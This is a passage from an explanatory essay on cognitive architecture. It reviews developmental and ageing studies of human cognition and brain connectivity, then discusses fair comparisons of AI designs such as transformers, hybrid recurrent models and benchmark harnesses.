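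This clearly shows that a piece of cortex has no fixed job. But a blind person's language system may have expanded into cortex that was receiving no signals from the eyes, without any change of architecture. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that even calling this an expansion overstates the change, because such regions already had some capacity for their new role and experience only strengthened it. The stronger connection with the frontal lobe could still be a new link, and so a change of architecture, but researchers would have to show that sighted people lack the link rather than just use it less.

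## Reading the evidence from childhood and ageing

Sloman's last piece of evidence was how a person's abilities change between infancy and old age. Learning and tuning alone could explain most of the changes psychologists have measured, though brain scans of newborns provide at least one good candidate for a change of architecture.

### When children learn better than adults

Adults have better working memory and attention than young children and do better on most mental tests. *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history* (Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments in which younger people sometimes did better.

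One experiment used a machine that lit up when someone put certain blocks, called "blickets", on top. Adults usually assume that one blicket is enough, but the machine could also follow a less familiar rule that required two at once. Some participants first watched a demonstration that supported the two-blicket rule, and then saw some new blocks. Block D did nothing by itself, but the machine lit up when D and another block, F, were on it together. Participants never saw F tested alone. If one blicket is enough, F must be a blicket and D is not, but if the machine needs two, both are blickets.

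| Age | Called D a blicket after the two-blicket demonstration |
|---|---|
| 4 | 92% |
| 6–7 | 56% |
| 9–11 | 60% |
| 12–14 | 28% |
| Adults | 25% |

Across all ages, only 13% of participants chose D after a demonstration of the ordinary rule, and 15% did after no demonstration, so the younger children were not simply calling every block a blicket.

Adults may have done worse because they know more about machines. Suppose the demonstration is ten times as likely under the two-blicket rule as under the ordinary one. A child who starts out thinking the two rules are equally likely should then be 91% sure of the two-blicket rule. An adult who starts out giving that rule a 5% chance should be only 34% sure. Both have applied the same correct reasoning to the same evidence, and they differ only in what they had learned before.

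The other experiment is harder to explain by knowledge alone. Participants watched dolls play, or refuse to play, on risky toys and then explained the dolls' behaviour. Western adults tend to explain behaviour by personality even when the situation is the better explanation. Without any evidence, 12- to 14-year-olds shared this bias, scoring 0.24 out of 2 for situational explanations, compared with 0.93 for four-year-olds and 0.38 for adults. Yet when the evidence favoured the situation, they gave more situational explanations than either six-year-olds or adults. Gopnik and colleagues suggest that adolescents are especially interested in new social possibilities, because of puberty, new experiences or both. This stronger interest would be a change in tuning.

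Children's advantage also depends on the task. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* describes them as more flexible when they have no prior knowledge or explicit rules to follow. For instance, children aged 7 to 11 who had watched someone solve a puzzle box came up with fewer new solutions.

### One model for every age

Gopnik and colleagues compare growing up to simulated annealing, a method computers use to search for good solutions. The program begins with large, partly random jumps and often accepts a worse solution than the one it has. It gradually accepts fewer of these, until it accepts almost nothing but improvements. The early jumps help for the same reason that it helps a hiker looking for the highest hill in thick fog to wander a bit first. If she only walks uphill, she will probably end up on the nearest hill.

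In *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023) tested the comparison with 281 people aged 5 to 55. Participants played a game with 64 covered tiles that paid different rewards. Neighbouring tiles paid similar amounts, and players had 25 choices per round, so it made sense to explore at first and then return to the best tiles. Even the five- and six-year-olds did better than chance, but rewards increased with age. The youngest players kept trying new tiles when they could have gone back to good ones, and the extra exploring did not lead them to better tiles than older players found.

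The researchers modelled each player's choices in three steps, each with one adjustable setting:

- The model estimates the reward of every tile from the tiles already tried. The generalisation setting determines how far a result carries over to tiles nearby.
- It adds a bonus to tiles whose reward is uncertain. The exploration setting determines the size of the bonus.
- It chooses a tile, usually one with a high total. The temperature setting determines how often it chooses a lower one.

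In the last step, the probability of choosing a tile is proportional to e^(value ÷ temperature). If there are only two tiles and their values differ by 0.1, a player with a temperature of 0.03 picks the better one 97% of the time, while a player with a temperature of 0.1 picks it 73% of the time.

This model predicted people's choices better than versions that lacked one of the three components, although it was not clearly better for five- and six-year-olds. The settings changed quickly in childhood and then levelled off. Temperature fell until about age 8 and the exploration bonus until about 9, while generalisation increased until about 13. So the same three components describe children and adults, but their settings differ.

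Giron and colleagues then worked out how well a million combinations of settings would do in the game. They started several search algorithms, including simulated annealing, from the settings of the five- and six-year-olds. Until adolescence, the best algorithm's settings changed in much the same way as real children's. After that, its settings moved towards wider generalisation and more exploration than adults use. But none of the algorithms earned reliably more than adults aged 25 to 55. The researchers suggest that people stop short of those later settings because generalising widely and tracking uncertainty take mental effort. If so, adults may be close to the best their limited resources allow.

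These results show that a person can improve a great deal at a task through tuning alone, but they don't rule out other changes. Giron and colleagues removed components from their model but did not test a rival model in which a new component appears at some age. Their model also predicted younger children's choices less accurately, and the researchers acknowledge that these children may have tried strategies it does not include.

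### Growth, pruning and new pathways

A young brain forms many more synapses, the contacts between neurons, than it keeps. In 1979 Peter Huttenlocher reported that their density in one part of the frontal cortex was about 50% higher in children aged one or two than in adults. As Gopnik and colleagues explain, the brain later strengthens some of these connections and prunes others, which makes it more efficient but less flexible. Most of this happens inside large parts of the brain, so it counts as tuning or learning under the rule of scale.

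In *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025) studied the connections between brain regions in 3,802 people, from newborns to 90-year-olds, using scans from nine earlier projects. The scans track how water moves in the brain, which software uses to estimate the routes of nerve fibres. The researchers divided every brain into the same 90 regions, which gives 4,005 possible connections, and kept the strongest 10% in each person.

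They then calculated 12 measures of each network. Global efficiency, for example, is high if it takes only a few steps to get from any region to any other. Modularity is high if the regions form groups with many connections inside them and few between them. Eleven of the measures changed with age. The researchers combined these in 968 different ways, each producing a single path through the ages, and recorded where each path changed direction. These turning points clustered around ages 9, 32, 66 and 83.

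| Ages | Main trend |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | Global efficiency falls |
| 9–32 | Global efficiency rises and modularity falls |
| 32–66 | Both trends reverse, and change is slower |
| 66–83 | Modularity continues to rise |
| 83–90 | Only one measure still has a clear relationship with age |

Mousley and colleagues call the period from age 9 to 32 "adolescence". The label means only that the brain's network keeps changing in the same general direction during those years, not that a 30-year-old has a teenager's brain. A turning point also doesn't mean that the brain has gained or lost a part. The researchers divided every brain into the same regions, so they could not have found a new one. According to earlier work they cite, a newborn's brain network already has hubs and modules like an adult's.

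The exact ages are also somewhat uncertain. They depend partly on how flexible a curve the researchers drew through the data, and the turning point at 66 was the least distinct. The oldest group had only 93 people, who may have been healthier than most people their age. The analysis used one scan per person, so the researchers did not observe anyone's brain passing through a turning point.

A pathway that may be missing at birth gives Sloman better support. In 2011 Daniela Perani and colleagues scanned two-day-old babies and could not detect a bundle of fibres that, in adults, connects areas involved in hearing speech with a frontal region important for grammar. If the bundle develops after birth, it is a new link between large parts, and so a change of architecture. However, the scans may have missed thin fibres that had not yet acquired their fatty insulation. *Multiscale brain development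 across the human lifespan* warns that maps made from such scans are uncertain about long-range connections such as this one.

Researchers could easily mistake a new use of existing brain connections for the growth of new ones, as learning to read shows. Literate adults have a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words. In 2016 Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported on children they had scanned at age five, before the children could read, and again at eight. The children's connections at five predicted where this patch would be at eight, so they had apparently learned to read using connections they already had.

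### Abilities that peak at different ages

In the 1960s the psychologists John Horn and Raymond Cattell developed a distinction between fluid and crystallised ability. Fluid ability, or fluid intelligence, is what people use for unfamiliar problems such as continuing a pattern of shapes. Crystallised ability consists of knowledge and skills people acquire from their culture, such as vocabulary. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* counts speed and memory as fluid abilities too, and points out that many tasks need both kinds. Naming as many animals as possible in a minute, for example, requires knowing a lot of animals and recalling them quickly.

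Crystallised ability grows mostly because people learn more. A fall in fluid ability suggests that some process has become slower or less reliable, which can happen without changing how the processes fit together.

In 2015 Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine published a study of when different abilities peak. They tested 21,926 visitors to a website, aged 10 to 71, as Pacific Standard's *At What Age Does Your Brain Peak?* reports. The Psychologist gives these peak ages:

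| Task | Age of best performance |
|---|---|
| Quickly matching digits to symbols | 18 |
| Remembering what one has just seen | 25 |
| Remembering a series of numbers | early to mid-30s |
| Judging emotions from people's eyes | 40 to 60 |
| Vocabulary | late 60s or early 70s |

Visitors to a website may not be typical, so Hartshorne and Germine also analysed older data from standard intelligence and memory tests. MIT News reports that they again found no single peak.

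The best age for thinking as a whole therefore depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose a person scores 10 for speed at age 20, 8 at 40 and 5 at 60, and scores 4, 8 and 10 for knowledge at the same ages. With equal weights, the averages are 7, 8 and 7.5, so the person peaks at 40. The best of the three ages is 20 if speed counts three times as much as knowledge, and 60 if knowledge counts three times as much as speed.

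In 2025 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski combined 16 traits, including reasoning, knowledge, emotional intelligence and personality traits such as conscientiousness, and concluded that overall functioning peaks between 55 and 60. The combined score may be a reasonable guide to who is ready to run a hospital, though it would be a poor one for choosing competitive video game players. It does not measure general intelligence alone.

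### Why age differences are not the same as change

Hartshorne and Germine ran a cross-sectional study, which compares people of different ages at roughly the same time. The main mistake in reading such a study is to treat differences between age groups as changes within people. A 70-year-old and a 30-year-old also grew up in different decades, with different schools, diets and jobs, and the differences that result are called cohort effects.

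Suppose test scores rise by 0.3 points for each later year of birth, which is about the rate James Flynn found in several countries during the 20th century. A man born in 1956 scores 100 throughout his adult life. A man born in 1996 scores a constant 112, because 40 × 0.3 is 12. A researcher who tests both in 2026 will find that the 70-year-old scores 12 points lower than the 30-year-old, although neither has declined. If the older man had lost 5 points, the difference would be 17.

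Cohort effects may also help explain why Hartshorne and Germine found such a late peak for vocabulary. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Skills Peak at Different Ages Across Adulthood*, the researchers thought today's adults might keep improving for longer than earlier generations because they have more education and read more at work.

A longitudinal study avoids the problem by testing the same people more than once. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) used tests of literacy and numeracy that 3,263 Germans took twice, 3.5 years apart. In cross-sectional data from 25 countries, average scores start falling between the late twenties and early thirties. But when the researchers linked the changes measured at each age, average literacy rose until age 46 and numeracy until 41.

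They also divided workers by how often they used these skills at work and at home, for instance to read letters or calculate costs. Those who used a skill more than the median worker showed no average decline by 65, the oldest age in the data, while the others began to decline in their mid-thirties. Practice may well preserve skills, but declining skills could also lead people to avoid tasks that need them.

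Retesting can mislead because people with unusually low scores have often had a bad day, so they tend to do better next time even if their ability is the same. Hanushek and colleagues corrected for this. Without the correction, people who often used numeracy would have appeared to lose it after 40.

Practice and dropout can also hide real decline. Suppose 100 people score 100 at the age of 70. Ten years later, half have fallen to 90 and the rest have not changed, so the true average is 95. If half of those who declined have died or left the study, the average among the remaining 75 people is 96.7. If practice adds 3 points to their scores, the measured average is 99.7, a decline of 0.3 points instead of 5.

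Cross-sectional studies can therefore make decline look earlier and steeper than it is, while longitudinal studies can make it look later and milder. Researchers can estimate the effect of practice by comparing returning participants with newcomers of the same age, and they can check whether the people who dropped out scored lower to begin with. Giron and colleagues cited practice effects as a reason for not retesting players on the same game as they grew up.

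### Gains and losses that go together

The different peak ages suggest that older people can make up for lost speed with greater knowledge. In 2022 Elliot Tucker-Drob and colleagues analysed two large longitudinal studies and found that changes in fluid and crystallised ability were strongly correlated. People who lost the most fluid ability tended to gain the least knowledge, or even to lose some. This limits compensation, because these are the people who most need extra knowledge (Medical Xpress, 2022).

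Fluid ability and knowledge can move in opposite directions on average even if people who lose less fluid ability also gain more knowledge. For example, if Anna loses 5 points of fluid ability and gains 8 points of knowledge, while Ben loses 15 and gains 2, then on average they lose 10 points of fluid ability and gain 5 points of knowledge, but Anna does better than Ben on both.

Comparing people of almost the same age removes most cohort effects, and the pattern remains. *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort* reports that a single broad factor accounts for much of the variation in how people's abilities change with age. Like g, such a factor could have one cause or many, and it could arise without a change of architecture. For example, poor circulation might harm every part of the brain, or weaker fluid ability might make it harder to learn new facts.

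The relationships between abilities may change over a lifetime. *Transformations in the Couplings Among Intellectual Abilities and Constituent Cognitive Processes* tested 291 people aged 6 to 89 and found that abilities were more closely related in childhood and old age than in between. This could mean that the mind divides into separate parts and later merges them again. The bottlenecks in process overlap theory could also produce this pattern, if weak attention limits most scores in childhood and old age but fewer in between.

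### Wider brain activity in old age

Older adults often use more of the brain than younger adults do for the same task. In some memory tasks, for example, young people show activity mainly on one side of the prefrontal cortex, while older people show it on both. The extra regions may be compensating for those that no longer work as well. Or regions may have become less selective in what they respond to, which is called dedifferentiation, in which case the extra activity doesn't help with the task.

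In 2002 Roberto Cabeza and colleagues found evidence for compensation by comparing young adults with older adults who did well or poorly on memory tests. Only the older adults who did well used both sides of the prefrontal cortex. In 2004 Simone Rossi and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt one side at a time while people tried to recognise pictures. In younger people, disrupting the right side impaired recognition more than disrupting the left. This difference faded with age, so both sides seemed to contribute in older people.

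Other results favour a loss of specialisation. In 2004 Denise Park and colleagues found that areas of visual cortex that respond mainly to faces, places or words were less selective in older adults. In 2018 Alexa Morcom and Richard Henson found that the extra prefrontal activity did not contain additional information about the task, as it should have if it was helping. But in 2024 Ethan Knights and colleagues, including Morcom and Henson, found additional information in an area at the back of the brain when older people solved fluid reasoning problems. Compensation and loss of specialisation probably both occur, in different regions and tasks.

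Compensation would be the more interesting result for Sloman, because a region that takes on a new job changes how the brain divides its work. But young adults also use additional regions when a task is difficult enough, and older adults may start using them on easier tasks. As with the visual cortex of blind people, a new use would not by itself show that the architecture had changed.

### Changing roles or plain damage

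A mix of abilities that changes with age may be useful in itself. Gopnik (2020) argues in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that a long, protected childhood lets people explore widely before they have to act effectively. Orangutans show a similar pattern. *The ontogeny of exploratory object manipulation behaviour in wild orangutans* reports that they explore objects most at about two years old and hardly at all by weaning, at around seven or eight.

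Exploring less with age can be the best policy for a single unchanging design, which needs only a setting for how much to explore that falls over time. Suppose a forager gathers 5 kilograms of food a day at a familiar spot. If she spends a day looking for somewhere better, she loses that day's food but has a one-in-ten chance of finding a place that yields 6 kilograms a day. The expected gain is 0.1 kilograms on each later day, so the search increases her expected total only if she will be foraging for more than 50 more days. A child has decades ahead, and has parents who provide food in the meantime.

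It is harder to argue that old age is an adaptation. Older people have useful roles. Gopnik and colleagues mention the care grandmothers provide, and *Job Crafting* suggests that accumulated knowledge helps explain why older workers do not, on the whole, perform worse at their jobs. But a role can use an old person's knowledge without being the reason people lose speed with age, and nobody has shown that losing speed makes people more knowledgeable.

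In 1952 the biologist Peter Medawar gave a reason to think that much of ageing is simply damage. Suppose that 3% of people die each year from accidents and infections, whatever their age. Only 16% of newborns would reach 60, and most of them would have finished having children by then. Natural selection can do little about a defect that appears so late. On this view, slower thinking in old age is very weak evidence about what makes a mind well designed.

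The damage explanation fits the way many abilities decline together, and it probably accounts for much of the loss of fluid ability. It applies much less to childhood, when natural selection is at its strongest and most of the changes improve performance. Sloman's case for useful change within one person is therefore stronger if it rests on infants rather than old people.

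## Comparing artificial architectures fairly

Engineers can train two artificial networks with different architectures on the same data, with the same amount of computation, and give both the same tests. If the results differ, the training data can't be the reason. Nobody can run a similar experiment on children, because it would require raising two groups with different brain architectures and identical experiences. Even with artificial networks, though, such experiments are hard to run fairly. On 30 October 2025, two Chinese companies that had each compared a newer design with the standard one published opposite conclusions.

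### The main designs in late 2026

Most language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The most common design is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately.

In a mixture-of-experts transformer, a layer has many small feed-forward parts, or experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so the model can store a great deal without using all of it for every token. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes one example, M2, from the Chinese company MiniMax. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but only 9.8 billion are active for each token.

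Hybrids replace most of the attention with recurrent layers, which summarise everything so far in a fixed-size state. The largest open example is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and sends each token to 16 of 896 experts (Kimi, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* list full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one, or 24 of 93 layers. NVIDIA uses state-space layers, a type of recurrent layer. Its models consist mostly of these layers and experts, with a few attention layers (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). NVIDIA kept this combination in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

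A diffusion language model starts with a passage of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. In 2025 Shen Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind that did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size.

In 2022 the French computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a different kind of system, an agent with separate modules for perception, short-term memory, rating outcomes, proposing actions and setting up the other modules for the task. Its central module is a world model, which predicts an abstract summary of what each action would lead to, rather than every pixel. In 2025 Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. The team used it to plan how robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories could pick up and move objects.

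Of these designs, LeCun's is the clearest example of a different architecture in Sloman's sense, because it divides the work of a whole agent among new parts. But V-JEPA 2 and LLaDA are both built from transformers. A hybrid also counts as a different architecture because it has two kinds of memory with different strengths, though the change is smaller.

De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that no formal framework yet exists for comparing the architectures of general agents. They separate how modules connect from how each module does its job. In a car factory, for example, the wheel goes on after the axle whether a person or a robot tightens the bolts. By that standard, a transformer and a hybrid might have the same architecture and differ only in how their modules work internally.

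### How attention and a fixed state work

An attention layer handles each new token in four steps:

1. It turns the token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the query with the keys of all the tokens so far.
3. It converts the results into weights that add up to 1, with the best matches getting the largest weights.
4. It multiplies every value by its weight and adds up the results.

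In a text where Anna lives in Lima and Ben in Oslo, the query at a later mention of Anna's city can match the key for "Lima" and retrieve its value. However, the layer must compare each token with all the tokens before it. That takes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 50 million, a hundred times as many, for one of 10,000. The layer must also store every key and value.

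A recurrent layer stores only its state, a table of numbers that never grows. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out how Kimi Delta Attention, the recurrent layer in Kimi K3, updates this table:

1. It lets the old contents fade, some faster than others.
2. It uses the new token's key to look up the value that the faded table predicts.
3. It subtracts the prediction from the token's actual value to find the error.
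4. It writes part of the error into the table.

Suppose the table holds 10 under some key, fading reduces this to 9, and the new value is 4. The error is 4 − 9 = −5. If the layer adds half of this error to the stored 9, the table holds 6.5. The layer does the same amount of work for each token, so ten times as many tokens take ten times the work.

The disadvantage is that a fixed table can hold only a limited amount of information. Suppose a model has to read 10,000 random tokens and then repeat them exactly. Random tokens have no pattern to compress, so if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each one carries log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, and the state must hold about 156,000 bits.

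*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) gives the state size for a simple recurrent layer of this family with a single head (one copy of the mechanism). If keys and values have d numbers each, the state has d² + d numbers. With d = 128, that makes 16,512 numbers, or about 264,000 bits at 16 bits each, enough for at most 17,000 random tokens. The practical limit is far lower, because a table can keep at most 128 keys of this length completely separate, and further entries start to blur into the others. Real models have many heads and layers, which raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

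### Remembering facts and following changes

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a text of about 32,000 tokens, an ordinary attention layer needs 485 times as much memory as the paper's recurrent layer, or 121 times as much if groups of attention heads share their keys and values.

A model might need both attention and recurrent layers. Attention is good at recall, such as finding the 36th entry in a long list. Recurrent layers are better at keeping track of something that changes, as in the shell game, where a player follows a pea hidden under one of several cups while someone swaps the cups. The order of the swaps matters and their number can grow without limit, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A recurrent layer can update its state after each swap.

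Whether it can do this depends on how much of the old contents the update removes. Suppose two cells hold 3 and 7 and the layer has to swap them. The usual update can at best replace both numbers with their average, 5, which loses the original values. Merrill and colleagues double the part of the update that removes old contents, so the cells end up holding 7 and 3. The hybrids from Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team lack this change.

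Some tasks need both abilities. For example, a program might swap the values of several variables many times and then use one of them to pick an entry from a long list. When Merrill and colleagues trained small models on this task, the transformer and the purely recurrent network failed as the problems got longer, while the hybrid stayed accurate. The combined design does better here because such tasks need both abilities and combining the parts has few drawbacks.

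The proof that transformers can't do such tasks depends on an unproven conjecture about computational complexity and covers only models that answer without writing out any steps, as *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) points out. A transformer that writes down the pea's position after every swap can look it up later. In practice, the advantage of a hybrid may therefore be that it can do the same tasks as a transformer with shorter notes.

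### Comparisons with equal data and computation

Comparisons before 2025 gave mixed results. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that transformers predicted text better than LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, mainly because LSTMs made little use of text more than about 100 tokens back. Among transformers of the same size, shape hardly mattered, and one with 6 wide layers did almost as well as one with 48 narrow ones. In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten designs and found that the best one depended on the model's size. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that convolutional networks, which many researchers thought outdated, could match transformers at classifying images given similar amounts of computation.

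Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, ran a much larger test at Moonshot. They trained three models with 48 billion parameters each, using the same recipe. One had full attention throughout. The other two were hybrids, one with an existing recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, and one with the team's own Kimi Delta Attention. The Chinese translation of their report, *Kimi 线性* (2026), gives these scores after 1.4 trillion tokens of training:

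| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (finding information in long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long texts) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |

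Kimi Linear, a hybrid, won most of the tests but tied on MATH and lost on LongBench v2, so the scores don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim of a sizeable advantage over full attention on all tasks. The older hybrid did worse than full attention on long texts. The result depended on which recurrent layer the hybrid used, so it is too broad to conclude that hybrids beat transformers.

The team also trained smaller models of five sizes and fitted a curve to each architecture's results. If C is the amount of training computation, the prediction error was 2.3092 × C^−0.0536 for full attention and 2.2879 × C^−0.0527 for the hybrid. In the range they tested, full attention needed about 1.16 times as much computation to reach the same error. But its error falls slightly faster as C grows, so if the curves held, full attention would be better beyond roughly 100 times the computation used to train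 the 48-billion-parameter models. Five small models can't establish such a tiny difference in slope, so this isn't a forecast, but it does mean that a 16% advantage at one scale is weak evidence about a much larger one.

Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, found a bigger advantage when they compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a transformer of almost the same size, about 7 billion parameters. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens and the same prediction error on web text with 35% fewer. The advantage may be bigger partly because Olmo 3 is a weaker baseline. Three quarters of its attention layers cover only the most recent 4,096 tokens, and those were the layers that Merrill and colleagues replaced.

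The later stages of the comparison were less evenly matched. After the main training, the hybrid was better at mathematics but worse at programming, where it scored 17.1 against the transformer's 19.6. After a further round of training it was ahead in every main subject, but by then it had received a data mixture from a larger Olmo model and trained in batches twice the size. On texts of 64,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues report a gain from 70.9 to 85.0. When they adapted both models to long texts by the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so less than half of the gain can be credited to the design alone. On texts of 4,000 tokens, the transformer did better.

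### What a fair test requires

A fair comparison of two designs involves at least these steps:

1. Decide which resource to hold equal: parameters, training data, training computation or the cost of running the finished model.
2. Put the same effort into choosing good settings for each design.
3. Train several sizes of each and compare the trends.
4. Repeat some of the runs to find out how much scores vary by chance.
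5. Include tests of the weaknesses that each design is likely to have.
6. Measure speed on named hardware, with equally well-developed software.

Which architecture is better can depend on whether computation or data is scarce. In 2024 Nie and colleagues estimated that diffusion models needed about 16 times as much computation as ordinary language models to predict text equally well. In 2025 Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues trained both kinds of model repeatedly on the same data. With little data and plenty of computation, the diffusion models performed better, because they kept learning from repeated text long after the others had stopped. A laboratory short of chips and one short of text could therefore each be right to choose a different design.

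Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good designs look better. Suppose two designs are equally good and scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. A team tries 20 settings for its own design and one for its rival's, then reports the best result for each. On average, its own design will appear about 1.9 points better.

The Kimi team's tests show how much a minor choice can matter. Their hybrid had a perplexity of 5.65, against 5.77 for full attention (lower is better). When they changed one mathematical function in the hybrid's output, its perplexity rose to 5.81. If they had started with that function and stopped there, they might have concluded that full attention was better. To their credit, they tuned the full-attention models carefully for the scaling curves and then used the same training settings for the hybrid. But they had already used earlier tests to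 choose the hybrid's mixture of layers.

Companies often report the combined effect of several changes. Kimi says that Kimi K3 turns computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, but this figure combines the effects of new layers, more experts, and better training methods and data, and Kimi doesn't estimate how much the architecture contributed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports the effect of replacing only the recurrent layer. In models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, changing from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention raised scores on a version of MMLU-Pro by 5 points. That is more than the 3.8-point difference between full attention and Kimi Linear on MMLU-Pro, although the models and test conditions were different. This suggests that refining one component can matter as much as changing the overall design.

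### A weakness that small models hid

*Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Haohai Sun, explains why MiniMax returned to full attention for M2 after building a large hybrid. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the usual tests and in experiments with small models. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at reasoning that links several facts, such as finding out who composed a film's music, where that person was born, and who governed the place at the time. The team created tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to have caught up, but they didn't know whether the improvement would last in a still larger model.

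In a comparison of 72 models trained for the study, *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found a similar blind spot in average prediction error. The proportion of attention layers made little difference to how well a model predicted ordinary text, but models with more attention layers recalled specific information much better. The study recommends three to six recurrent layers for each attention layer. But *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports that a ratio of seven to one works well with large training budgets, so the best proportion may also depend on scale.

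Sun also describes a failed attempt to convert a trained model from full attention to attention over a limited window. The model had learned early in training to attend to distant text, and further training could hardly change this. As with brain damage in an adult, the failure doesn't show how the model would have turned out with limited attention from the start.

MiniMax (2025) published its reasons on the day the Kimi Linear report appeared. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because MiniMax's hybrid used an older recurrent layer, Lightning Attention, which adds new information to its state regardless of what is already there. Both companies could be right about the layers they tested. But Sun gives no scores, so nobody outside MiniMax can judge how large the weakness was.

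VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that MiniMax's next model, M3, would use sparse attention, in which each token draws on only a selection of the earlier ones. In less than two years, the company had moved from a hybrid to full attention and then to sparse attention.

### One model, two harnesses

The most dramatic recent effect of a design change came from outside the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. An AI model plays through a harness, the software that manages its memory, tools and repeated calls. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses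 the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best results were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the second, but at different reasoning effort settings. At the same setting, the second harness added 36 to 81 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did much better with the second harness and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

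GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed a similar effect. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

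Astra's parameters were the same with both harnesses, so neither its learning nor its internal layers can explain the difference. The change of harness altered how Astra's reasoning on one move connected to its reasoning on the next, and how it stored the past. If we count the model and harness together as the agent, this is a difference in architecture by the rule of scale, and it is clearer than any we could find by comparing Newton and Mozart. Rosenbloom notes that language-model architectures lack the deliberate, self-monitoring search found in many cognitive architectures. A harness can supply some of the memory that such a search needs.

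Preserved reasoning still may not be the better design for every model. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness removes something Astra learned to rely on. A model trained from the beginning with only its own notes might have learned to take better ones. Kimi K3 has the same dependence, and Kimi warns that the model's output can become very unstable if a harness fails to return its earlier thinking.

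Comparisons between models are only meaningful if the harness is the same. Many reports, including TNW's first one, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the Standard harness and Astra had not. On the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses, one to compare models under identical conditions and the other to show how well each does with the memory system its developer designed for it.

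Astra's notes also bear on LeCun's proposal. According to ARC Prize, Astra worked out compact rules for each game and used them to plan its moves, so it built something like a world model without having a separate module for one. But these games are small, closed and fully predictable, and a model that plays them this way might still need a dedicated world model to control a robot in a kitchen.

### Why so many models are transformers

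Most developers have settled on transformers or on hybrids that contain some of their parts. This may be because transformers are close to the best design for general learning, or because they suit the chips, software and investments that happen to exist.

People often support the first explanation with *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that general methods that benefit from more computing power, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that depend on researchers' knowledge of a subject. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Transformers fit this description because they build in few assumptions about language and improve steadily with size. Hybrids fit it too, so the argument isn't a reason to prefer either one. In a 2025 interview, Sutton suggested that language models might become another example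 of the mistake of relying on human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written and not from their own experience.

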